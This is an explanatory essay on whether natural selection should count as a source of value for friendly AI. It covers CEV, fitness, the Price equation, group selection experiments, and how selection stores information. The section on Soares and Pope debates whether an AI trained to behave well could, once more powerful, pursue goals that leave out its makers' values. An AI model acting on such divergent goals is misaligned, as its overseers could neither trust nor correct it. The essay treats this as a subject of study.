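# Whether evolution should be treated as a source of value when designing friendly AI

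## What does it mean to call evolution a source of value?

A friendly AI is a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity. Its builders have to decide what it should value, and most proposals start from what humans value. Natural selection shaped the brains that hold those values. The process has no foresight, and a large share of the organisms born die without descendants. Writers on friendly AI disagree about what role this history should play. Some treat it only as an account of how our values arose. Others see evolved instincts as a store of information that a designer would be foolish to discard, and a few want to use selection itself to judge values or to keep producing new ones.

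### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences between its members affect how many offspring they leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Charles Darwin's examples. Wolves differ in leg length, and those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. On average they raise more pups, which tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over many generations. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents pass the advantage on.

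A small reproductive advantage is enough for a variant to spread through a population. Suppose one wolf in a hundred carries a long-leg variant, each pup inherits its type from a single parent, and carriers leave 10 per cent more surviving pups than other wolves. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Carriers are a majority after 49 generations and more than 99 per cent of the population after 97. No wolf has to want longer legs, and the calculation does not include whether long legs are good for wolves or for deer.

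Biologists define an organism's fitness as its expected reproductive success relative to its rivals. A long-legged wolf that dies in a rockfall before its first litter still had high fitness, even though it left no offspring. If fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, "survival of the fittest" would only mean that those who leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. That would explain nothing, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* treats Darwin's explanation as depending on what the term means.

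Inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives who share genes. *An Alien God*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a gene that leads an animal to give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has an even chance of carrying the same gene. On average, the gene gains one and a half units for the one it loses, so it can spread even though it harms the animal that makes the sacrifice.

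### Friendly AI and the choice of goals

Yudkowsky also brought the term "friendly AI" into use. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies it to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour, so it does not require the machine to copy human friendship instincts or any other product of human evolution. It rules out designs that would fail once the AI became more capable or better informed.

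Intelligence alone will not determine what such a system pursues. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the example of an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thinks a short list of moral principles would work little better. The value people place on an outcome *x* can be modeled as a sum, *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + …, with one part for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, though he concedes that real minds do not work this way. Ten commandments would at best approximate the first ten parts. An AI built on them would disregard the rest, and might restrict people's liberty to keep them from harm. The list also provides no way to correct any mistakes in it.

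The designer could instead let humanity decide. But "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," as Yudkowsky put it, because the designer still has to specify whose wishes count and how the machine should interpret them.

Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is one such specification. Under CEV, an AI would work out what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky explains the first condition with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for B even though he chose A. The condition about the people we wish to be covers a harder case, in which Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who doesn't act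 on hatred. If Fred would be horrified at the killing once his hatred had faded, the extrapolation excludes his wish to kill Steve.

"Coherent" refers to agreement across people, which depends on more than numbers. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure that the extrapolated wishes could replace, and he wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority".

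Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from existing human minds, with their love, fairness, mischief and appetite, and gives no separate weight to what evolution favors. But natural selection had a large part in making those minds, so even a designer who never considers evolution is working with its products.

### Four senses of "source"

Four different claims go under the phrase "evolution is a source of value":

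- Evolution as origin: selection caused our values.
- Evolution as record: evolved structures (organs, instincts, emotions and customs that selection has shaped) hold information about what we value or need.
- Evolution as standard: what selection favours is good because selection favours it.
- Evolution as continuing process: selection should go on producing new values, perhaps better than ours.

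All sides accept the claim about origin, but the other three are contested. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating support for one claim as support for another. The human taste for sugar is a value simple enough to illustrate all four.

Evolution can be called a source of value in the sense that human values originated in it. Ancestors who liked sweet food took in more energy and left more descendants. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why selection produced a liking for sugar instead of a wish for descendants. Animals could not foresee that sugary food eaten in autumn would become fat that lasted the winter, allowing them to mate in spring and have offspring in summer. Selection could instead reward them for something immediate that went along with reproduction, such as eating a sweet apple. On this account, the many things people want for their own sake began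 as rewards of that kind.

Genetic evidence partly supports the evolutionary story. Most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweetness. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025) analysed how 1,435 British and Finnish twins rated a strong sugar solution, and attributed 30 to 48 per cent of the variation in liking to genes. This estimate describes differences between living people, so it shows that the trait could respond to selection, but not that selection produced it.

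Cats provide a better clue. Li, Li and colleagues (2005) found in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* that one of the two genes for the cat's sweet receptor lacks 247 base pairs and produces no detectable protein. Tigers and cheetahs have the same deletion. The gene has accumulated further damage, as expected if selection no longer preserved it in animals that live on meat. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the diet or the gene changed first. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* (2022) reports 11 separate losses of the sweet receptor among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs and otters.

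Explaining how a taste for sugar evolved does not settle whether anyone should eat it. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause of a taste bud from its present consequence and from the meaning of eating chocolate. The cause is a long run of ancestors who ate apples and reproduced, and the consequence may be obesity. The meaning is "between you and your moral philosophy".

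The claim about record goes further than the claim about origin, because it means that someone who studied the taste would learn something worth knowing. This is true of sweetness, which signals both calories and safety, according to *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006), because sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. (Antifreeze is a modern exception, and its sweetness is deadly to many dogs.) A forager could therefore judge a plant with one quick taste before spending effort on gathering it, as Sapiens magazine explains.

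But the information concerns the world in which the taste evolved. Biologists speak of mismatch when an evolved trait stops serving its old function in a new environment. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) uses the sweet tooth as an example: a drive to eat ripe fruit whenever it turned up now operates all day, among refined sugars, and contributes to obesity and diabetes. When sugar rationing ended in Britain, consumption rose quickly with supply. Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, reports that household intake rose from about 41 grams a day in early 1953 to 63 by that summer, as the government eased the rules in stages, and to 72 thereafter. Mismatch may not fully explain bad diets. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* (2014) argues that past scarcity is not enough to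 account for them.

It is also unclear whether the taste for sweetness is a record of what bodies need, which is energy, or of what people enjoy, which is sweetness. The two differ in a shop full of cheap chocolate. Not everyone enjoys sweetness, either. Armitage and colleagues classed 42 per cent of their British twins, who were mostly middle-aged women, as sweet-dislikers, against 24 per cent of the Finns, who were in their early twenties. Designers can therefore agree on how the sweet tooth evolved but disagree about what it records, and some may think it more useful to measure people's blood sugar and ask them what they like for dessert.

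Someone who treats evolution as a standard of value thinks sugar was good for our ancestors *because* eating it raised their fitness, and that it is bad for us if eating it now lowers ours. Only reproduction counts, so if cake-lovers had more surviving grandchildren than other people, cake would be good, however many of them went blind from diabetes at seventy. A doctor who reads the sweet tooth as evidence about human energy needs has no reason to accept this, since she judges diets by health and uses the evolutionary record only as a clue. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* challenges the standard with a hypothetical offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that spreads your particular genes as effectively as possible. Most people would presumably refuse, but someone who applied the standard consistently would need a reason to do so.

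In the last sense, evolution is valued as a continuing process. The ancestors of cats lost the taste for sugar, and human descendants might lose it too, or acquire tastes that nobody now alive can imagine. People who value evolution in this sense think that a powerful AI should not prevent such changes by holding everyone to present preferences. This view neither follows from nor requires the view that fitness is the measure of good. If fitness were the measure, an engineer who could calculate the fittest design might build it and copy it exactly, leaving no variation for selection to work on. And a person can want selection to continue because it produces novelties, but judge them by beauty, kindness or anything else.

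### From facts to values

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that an argument cannot establish an "ought" unless one of its premises already contains one. For example, the argument that an AI ought to help us satisfy our liking for sugar because that liking helped our ancestors leave descendants needs a further premise. "We ought to do whatever helps us leave descendants" might work, at least while sugar still helps. "An AI ought to give people what they would want on reflection" might also work, provided that people would still want sugar. We cannot use biology to choose between these premises. The claim that evolution is the origin of our values is factual, and the claim that it is a record of them is largely factual,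 but the claim that it is the standard for them is an "ought" and needs a separate argument.

Some philosophers think an evolutionary ethics can derive an "ought" from an "is". In the 2009 dissertation *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, Felis argues that Aristotle, Kant and Mill all did this by identifying something that is in fact of intrinsic value to every human being, and that an evolutionary theory can do the same. A critic will reply that calling something intrinsically valuable already assumes an "ought". Others avoid the derivation. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes to define "human values" for an AI through the science of how behaviour evolved, but uses that science only to explain what people tend to judge right and why. The designer must still decide that the AI should serve those judgements.

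How much a value's evolutionary history matters also depends on whether moral realism is true. Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Antirealists deny this and hold that morality depends in some way on the attitudes of those who have it. For a realist, the worry is that selection may have given us moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce but are false. An antirealist does not think there is an independent moral truth to get wrong, but still has to say which of our evolved attitudes should count. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply this dispute to the choice of values for an AI. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which rival moral views share influence over the outcome.

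CEV is meant to work whether or not there is a chain of moral reasoning that any open-minded person would have to accept. If there is one, Yudkowsky argues, people who knew more and thought better would accept it, so the extrapolation would include it. If there is none, people have to settle the matter by deciding, and the extrapolation follows how they would decide. A realist could object that there might be moral truths human minds would never come to believe, however far one extrapolates them.

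### The two positions

The case against giving evolution any standing starts from the fact that selection has no mind or aim. Yudkowsky portrays it as an alien god, blind and indifferent to the creatures it shapes. It kept whatever copied itself, including wasps whose larvae eat living caterpillars. The fact that it made us gives us reason to study it, but not to defer to it. Although our values came from selection, we can use them to judge it and find it lacking. On this view, a designer should look to what people care about on reflection. Letting selection set an AI's goals would hand the future to whatever reproduces best, whether or not it loves, suffers or enjoys anything.

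The case for treating evolution as a source of value starts from how little any designer knows. Everything anyone has ever cared about came from selection, either directly or through the cultures that evolved minds built. Instincts and customs have been tested over countless lives and conditions, while the theories that would replace them are a few centuries old at most. A designer who discards an instinct or custom because she cannot explain it may learn its worth only after it is gone. Selection also produced love and curiosity where neither had existed, so it would be strange if it had already reached the best possible values when humans appeared. Phil Goetz objects on such grounds to fixing an AI's values at their present human form. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), warns that a society that halted evolution would risk becoming "a slowly rotting civilization,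 clinging on to its legacy values". Stefan Pernar goes furthest and defines goodness itself in evolutionary terms.

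## What does natural selection optimise, and how well?

Over a single generation, natural selection increases the share of a population that carries heritable traits whose carriers leave more offspring than their rivals. The population need not grow, nor its members live better, and sometimes the population shrinks and its members live worse.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who took up population genetics in London, published a general formula for this kind of change in 1970:

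*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an individual's score for some trait, *w* is the number of offspring it leaves, and a bar marks the population average. Δ*z̄* is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The last term covers differences in score between parents and offspring, and is zero if offspring have the same scores as their parents.

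Suppose half the predators in a valley hunt with restraint and leave 2 offspring each, while the greedy other half leave 3 each. Let *w* be a predator's number of offspring, and let *z* be 1 if it is greedy and 0 if it is restrained. The average of *w* is 2.5, and the average of *z* is the greedy share, 0.5. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of the two averages, or 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. If offspring copy their parents, the greedy share rises by 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. A direct count gives the same answer, since 100 predators leave 100 restrained young and 150 greedy ones.

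This calculation does not include the food supply. Suppose the greedy hunters have killed so much prey that every predator now raises only a tenth as many young, 0.2 for the restrained and 0.3 for the greedy. The covariance drops to 0.025 and the average to 0.25, so their ratio is still 0.1. The greedy share rises to 60 per cent as before, but the population falls from 100 to 25. After a second generation of famine, six or seven predators are left, and 69 per cent of them are greedy.

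Inheritance can also cancel the effect of selection. If one in six of the young born to greedy parents were restrained, the last term of the equation would be −0.25 and the greedy share would stay at half, even though greedy parents still had more young than restrained ones.

A theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 gives the part of the change in average fitness that comes from selection in fixed surroundings. In each generation, selection raises the average by the heritable variance in fitness divided by the average. In the valley, the variance in offspring number is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so the predicted gain is 0.1. The average does rise from 2.5 to 2.6, provided that the two types go on leaving 2 and 3 offspring. But a predator's surroundings include other predators, and the average can fall once a greedier majority has thinned out the prey. The theorem therefore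 doesn't prove that selection improves populations, although people sometimes read it that way.

Selection sometimes makes a population larger. If each type's success depends only on how crowded the population is, the type that can sustain itself at the highest density displaces the others, and numbers rise. In *Genetic analysis of a population of Tribolium. IX*, Desharnais, Dennis and Costantino (1990) started from the hypothesis that selection maximises equilibrium population size and measured that equilibrium in laboratory flour beetles. An earlier experiment in the series had supported the hypothesis, with adult numbers climbing towards an optimum. The condition fails in the valley because a greedy hunter depletes the shared food supply more than a restrained one, so the number of hunters alone does not determine how well each type does.

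### An engineer's complaints

In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky argues, mostly from anatomy, that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations, with nothing to coordinate them. Foxes have jaws that are good for catching rabbits, and rabbits have legs that are good for escaping foxes. Nobody designing a toaster would include one part to get electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Selection can produce such conflicts because fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits.

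The human retina illustrates natural selection's lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, so the nerves leave from the front and have to pass through the retina to reach the brain, which creates a blind spot. Other animals have evolved retinas that face the right way. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in one revision, but a mutation that only turned the cells round would blind the animal, and selection would remove it even if the complete redesign would have been better. The example is a little weaker because long cells in the human retina guide light through the nerve layer and recover some of the lost sharpness, though they don't remove the blind spot.

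Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will have no more calves, so a painless death would not reduce the number of copies of their genes. But a gene for dying painlessly would not leave more copies of itself than its rivals, so selection has no tendency to spread it. The same is true of any improvement that makes no difference to reproduction, even one with no drawbacks. Whether the elephants' suffering counts morally against evolution is a separate question.

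In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection can achieve a great deal. Mutation is random, but genes correlate with their carriers' reproduction, and over millions of years even a slight correlation can produce an eye. Selection stores limited information per generation, but it acts on every population at once and never stops. The computer scientist John Holland proved theorems about how efficiently evolving populations sample combinations of traits. A designer can recognise this power and still doubt that the result suits any human purpose. Yudkowsky compares selection to water, which reliably flows downhill regardless of who lives at the bottom.

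### Predators that did not hold back

Biologists once expected more of natural selection. *On The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023) describes a way of thinking in which any benefit a trait had for anything else could explain why it evolved. On this view, plants produced oxygen so that animals could breathe, and predators picked off the sick and old to keep the unfit from reproducing. George Williams attacked such reasoning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* in 1966. Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton had all believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, an idea biologists later abandoned.

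Ordinary selection can favour laying fewer eggs when that leaves more surviving offspring. Suppose a bird can lay either four large eggs, each with a 70 per cent chance of producing a surviving chick, or eight small ones, each with a 30 per cent chance. The large eggs yield 2.8 surviving chicks on average and the small ones 2.4, so selection favours the smaller clutch. This apparent restraint differs from the disputed prediction, which was that animals would give up descendants for the good of the population.

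Selection between groups can in principle favour restraint in hunting. Imagine two valleys with ten predators each. The first has eight restrained hunters and two greedy ones, so prey is plentiful, and the restrained leave 4 young each and the greedy 5. The second has two restrained hunters and eight greedy ones, so prey is scarce, and the restrained leave 1 each and the greedy 2. The greedy share rises in both valleys, from 20 to 24 per cent in the first and from 80 to 89 per cent in the second. Yet 34 of the 60 young are restrained, so the restrained share rises from 50 to 57 per cent overall, because the first valley produced far more young. This gain will not last unless something keeps the groups different, because the greedy continue to spread within each valley.

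*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, gives the condition for restraint to evolve as *C*/*B* < *F*ST. *C* is the cost to the restrained animal, *B* is the benefit to its neighbours, and *F*ST measures how much more genetically similar neighbours are than random members of the population. If restraint costs a fox one unit and brings its neighbours ten, *F*ST must exceed 0.1. The gene for helping a brother meets a condition of the same form, since its cost-to-benefit ratio of one third is below the brothers' relatedness of one half. The condition is harder for foxes to meet, because whichever fox comes next eats the rabbits that a restrained fox spares.

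A simulation that Yudkowsky cites shows that group selection can sustain altruism only under narrow conditions. It assumes that altruistic restraint lowers fitness by 3 per cent, groups made up entirely of altruists do twice as well as wholly selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those that die. Altruists and selfish individuals coexist under these generous assumptions, but doubling either the group size or the fitness loss lets selfishness take over completely. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists similar requirements: small groups, close relatives, few migrants and the extinction of whole groups. Most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation, though the debate continues.

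The requirements can be met. Indian meal moth larvae evolved lower rates of cannibalism in habitats that limited their movement, where a cannibal was more likely to eat its own relatives. For predators in general, the evidence went against Wynne-Edwards. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005), a review otherwise favourable to group selection, counts his account of population self-regulation among the approach's "dismal failures".

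### Wade's beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade set up selection between groups, which is rare in nature. He kept many small colonies of flour beetles, each founded by 16 adults, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment the largest colonies supplied the founders of the next round, and in another the smallest did. In a control series every colony founded one successor, so the only selection was between beetles within a colony.

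The colonies responded within three or four rounds. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, colonies selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged only 20. The control colonies fell from an average of more than 200 adults to near 50, which Wade attributed to strong selection among individuals. Starting each colony from 16 beetles also causes some inbreeding, which could have contributed to the fall. If Wade was right, ordinary competition within colonies cut the population by about three quarters, much as in the valley of greedy hunters.

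Yudkowsky's essay gives a different account of the small colonies, in which the beetles did not restrain their breeding and the adults instead "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites and could not find it. As he reads Wade's table, colonies selected for small size had lower average rates of adult cannibalism than the controls, and he found nothing about female larvae.

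Wade's text explains part of the discrepancy. The small colonies differed widely, which the averages don't show. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade attributed this variety to the many ways a population can stay small. So cannibalism was only one of several outcomes, and some colonies evolved something close to the low fertility that Wynne-Edwards's supporters had hoped for. Yudkowsky's "of course" is wrong, and the claim about female larvae has no visible support in the paper. A weaker version of his warning still holds, which is that someone who selects for an outcome will get whatever heritable route to it is available, including routes they would have hated.

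The experiments are also evidence against the idea that selection between groups is always weak. Goodnight reviewed a dozen laboratory studies, on organisms from thale cress to chickens, and every one found a significant response to group selection, usually larger than classical models predict. One reason is that those models assumed survivors mixed before forming new groups, whereas Wade kept the colonies' lineages apart, so differences between them could build up.

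Another reason is that selecting whole groups can preserve combinations that selection on individuals would miss. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected the mixed communities on traits such as population size. The communities responded, but when he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. The differences in population size did not return even when he paired a selected strain with an unselected strain of the other species, so the response depended on how two particular strains had come to live together.

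These results show that what selection produces depends heavily on how a population is divided up, so there is no single answer to what "evolution favours". They do not support the idea that predators evolve restraint in the wild, because in each case a person chose which groups would breed.

### Does selection have a goal?

An optimiser, with or without a mind, reliably pushes outcomes towards a high score on some measure. Wade's measure was the number of adults in a jar. It is harder to name a measure for natural selection, even when considering only fitness and not the welfare of populations.

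Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three throat colours. Aggressive orange males take territory from blue males, yellow males sneak past orange males to mate, and blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so the most successful colour keeps changing. Selection acts in every generation, but after a few years the population has roughly the same mix of colours as when it began, so selection hasn't increased any overall score.

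In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two uses of this kind of language that biologists often conflate. One treats an evolved organism as an agent, so that a bird "tries" to raise as many chicks as it can. The other treats selection itself as the agent, a Mother Nature who picks the best design from those on offer. Okasha defends the first use if the organism's traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to a single end, its fitness. A bird's wings, appetite and nesting habits mostly work together in this way, and asking what the bird is trying to achieve can help biologists discover more about them.

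The unity is incomplete even within one animal. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA, the *t* haplotype, that harms rival sperm and so reaches about 90 per cent of a male's offspring, while an ordinary gene reaches half. Two copies kill the mouse or leave a male sterile. We cannot describe all the parts of such a mouse as serving a single goal. Okasha is more sceptical about treating Mother Nature as an agent. The lizards give some reason for this, since an agent who chose the best design would not keep cycling through the same ones.

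On a more deflationary view, "fitness maximiser" is only a description, even when applied to organisms. Behavioural ecologists often model an animal as if it calculated how to maximise inclusive fitness, and these models predict foraging and mating rather well, but few behavioural ecologists have believed that animals' brains represent fitness. In the late 1980s the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby instead described animals as having a collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which responds to something, such as food or kin, that used to go along with reproduction. On this view, a bird has a preference for certain nest sites and a habit of stopping at four eggs, and its "goal" of maximising fitness is a summary of why those mechanisms spread.

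Okasha's defence is compatible with much of this, because treating a bird as an agent does not require that it have fitness in mind. The two sides disagree mainly about whether talk of goals adds understanding or just saves words. Either view makes it hard for an AI designer to defer to "what evolution wants". The designer could still set a machine to maximise inclusive fitness, but that goal would be the designer's choice, since selection has never pursued it in the way a planner would.

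### A thousand shards

*Thou Art Godshatter* asks why natural selection did not produce creatures that care about reproduction above all, if reproduction is all it has rewarded for billions of years. In Yudkowsky's description, such a creature would eat because it had worked out that it needed food to have descendants, and it would never bother with sex that involved contraception. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until she was too ill to be of net use, and would then kill herself.

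Yudkowsky considers a creature that wants only descendants to be a coherent design. Such a creature would not need hunger as a separate drive if it knew that starving creatures have no descendants. It also would not need curiosity for its own sake if it knew that inquisitive ancestors had left more offspring.

Evolution had no way to make inclusive fitness the single goal of human planning. Inclusive fitness is an abstract idea that nobody had before the twentieth century, and acting on it successfully takes detailed knowledge of how reproduction works. By the time human ancestors began to plan, their brains already ran on immediate rewards, like the taste of a sweet apple, and they used planning to get more of those rewards. Adding planning to this system was a small change, but replacing the system with a single goal would have needed something like a redesign of many parts at once, which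 the retina never got either.

People still want sweets, friends and music even when these don't help them reproduce. Yudkowsky calls this "a thousand shards of desire" and is glad of it, though he notes that he is judging as a human. These desires include a taste for novelty and elegance, which leads people to find the pursuit of fitness itself dull. He also thinks this outcome could be temporary, since another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce true fitness maximisers.

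### Soares, Pope and the lesson for AI

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a series of imagined offers to argue that humans are not fitness maximisers. In one, an engineer would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculated which places to live were safe and well stocked, and would compensate for any resulting loss of attractiveness to mates. A fitness maximiser should accept at once. Most people who love their children also do not love them for their DNA, which Soares illustrates by asking parents whether nearly everything of value would be gone if their children moved from biological bodies to silicon and no longer had genomes.

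If humans settle the galaxy and spread their genes further than any other animal has, that would not show that fitness was their goal. They would be very good at *increasing* fitness, but they might have gone for adventure or to get away from other people, and spread their genes as a side effect.

Soares's next conclusion is more controversial. He thinks that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include reproduction, the future would contain little that we value. On the savanna, caring about children served to spread people's genes well enough, but it became less reliable once people gained contraception and wealth. An AI might likewise behave well in training but, once it had far more power, find ways to satisfy its goals that leave out what its makers cared about.

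Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, accepts that humans do not pursue inclusive fitness but denies that this is strong evidence about AI. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Pope compares three levels of a learning system. A genome sets up how a brain learns, as training code does for an AI. The connections between neurons store what a person has learned, as an AI's weights do. In both systems, momentary activity applies what is stored to the present situation. Selection works almost entirely on the genome, and each generation has to learn its values and skills afresh, whereas AI training adjusts the weights, where the learned behaviour is stored.

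Soares and Yudkowsky treat the move from the savanna to the modern city as one system trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope sees two systems with similar genomes, each trained on different experiences. On his account, modern children learn to want ice cream because they eat it and their brains reward them, not because a love of honey acquired by ancestral humans later misfired. He advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions. He also notes that no ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have attached a reward to it, whereas an AI trained on human writing is constantly exposed to human values.

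Pope's distinction is sound and weakens the analogy somewhat. His advice is harder to follow than it sounds, as he partly admits, because developers often train with a learned reward without knowing exactly what it favours, so they may reward a bad action without recognising it. Soares's worry about extremes does not depend on the genome, because any system that learns from imperfect signals could end up with goals that match its makers' intentions only in familiar conditions.

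Neither side has conceded since. Yudkowsky and Soares again put the comparison with evolution at the centre of their argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another reply, from a 2024 online essay, is that selection aligned humans to social status surprisingly well. Status is fairly abstract, and people pursue it through follower counts and job titles that no ancestor saw. But our ancestors could perceive who outranked whom, and they felt the consequences within days, which was never true of inclusive fitness. Pope could therefore cite status as support for his position, since the learner had access to the concept and the rewards came promptly.

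## What information do evolved structures carry, and is it worth preserving?

A process without a goal can still leave useful information behind. If evolved structures are a record of what we value or need, a designer should want to know how much information they hold and what it concerns. Population geneticists have made good progress on estimating the amount. Inferring anything about value from that information is harder.

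### Counting bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. DNA has four letters, so it takes two bits to name the letter at one position. But a genome can be long even if selection had little to do with most of it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, therefore count only the information that selection contributed. Their measure compares how often each outcome would occur if evolution ran many times with selection and many times without it:

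*D* = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log₂ [*ψ*(*u*) / *φ*(*u*)]

Here *ψ*(*u*) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection, *φ*(*u*) is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose a gene has two versions that would each turn up half the time without selection. If selection makes the better version turn up every time, *D* is one bit. If the better version turns up 90 per cent of the time, *D* is 0.53 bits. If selection makes no difference, *D* is zero.

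By this measure, selection that fixes the letters at ten positions adds 20 bits. Positions not under selection add none, because their letters would differ from run to run.

### How fast selection adds information

Imagine 1,024 bacteria, each of a different type. In each generation the better half survive, and each survivor divides in two. The best type starts with one member and can at most double its share each generation, so it needs ten generations to fill the population. Picking one type out of 1,024 requires ten bits of information, so selection has supplied one bit per generation. Harsher selection supplies more, such as three bits per generation when only one in eight survives.

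Once all the bacteria are of one type, selection can't change the population until a new mutation appears. Sexual reproduction avoids this by reshuffling genes. Suppose each of 10,000 genes has a good and a bad version, and animals carry random mixtures averaging 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of the population then averages about 40 more than the whole, and if only that half breeds, the offspring average about 5,040. Because mating mixes the genes again, the offspring vary about as much as their parents' generation did, so selection can add roughly another 40 in the next generation. The gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of genes, so 100 times as many genes would give ten times the gain.

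The physicist David MacKay calculated in a 1999 paper that a whole population gains up to roughly one bit per generation if mutation is its only source of variation. If recombination supplies the variation, the population can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome. For a genome of 100 million letters, √*G* is 10,000.

Yudkowsky overlooked this effect of sex in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He assumed mammals get about one bit of selection per generation, and that it takes one death to remove one harmful mutation. Copying introduces about one error per hundred million letters, so he concluded selection could protect at most a hundred million letters, or 25 megabytes. His own computer simulation gave a different result, and he withdrew the figure. He still thought real species gain only about one bit per generation,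 since nobody sees them gaining thousands.

The LessWrong Wiki, a reference site attached to an online forum on rationality and AI, explains the error. Animals with more harmful mutations than average are more likely to die, so one death can remove many mutations at once. With random mating and perfect culling, the amount of DNA that selection can protect is proportional to 1/*μ*², rather than 1/*μ*, where *μ* is the error rate. For an error rate of one in a hundred million, this is something like 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times the length of the human genome.

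Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit on the information *D* that a population can gain in one generation:

Δ*D* ≤ *kNC*

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species in which selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. It equals one bit when each individual in the fitter half of a population has two offspring and the others have none. Some earlier theorists put the limit at *C*, so the new limit is higher by a factor of at least *N*.

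The earlier limits were lower because they left out luck. Suppose one animal in a population of 100 carries a new beneficial gene. Without selection, the gene has a 1 per cent chance of eventually spreading to every animal. Selection could guarantee that it spreads by letting only that animal reproduce, which would take 6.6 bits of selection and supply 6.6 bits of information. Weak selection improves the gene's chances only a little and supplies much less information in total, but it supplies more for each bit of selection, up to 100 bits in a population of 100.

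Weak selection on many genes can have a large combined effect. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each, in which every good version raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection biased each gene only moderately towards its good version, and each gene held 0.088 bits of information, but together the genes held 88 bits. A typical individual had roughly 670 good versions instead of the 500 expected by chance, and a number that high would practically never occur without selection.

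In principle, selection this efficient could have filled a tenth of the human genome with information in about a million generations. The old limit would have allowed only 30,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes, in the same time and with the same amount of selection. Hledík and colleagues doubt that our ancestors gained information so quickly. Some of the selection on them was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

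### Less than a gigabyte

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

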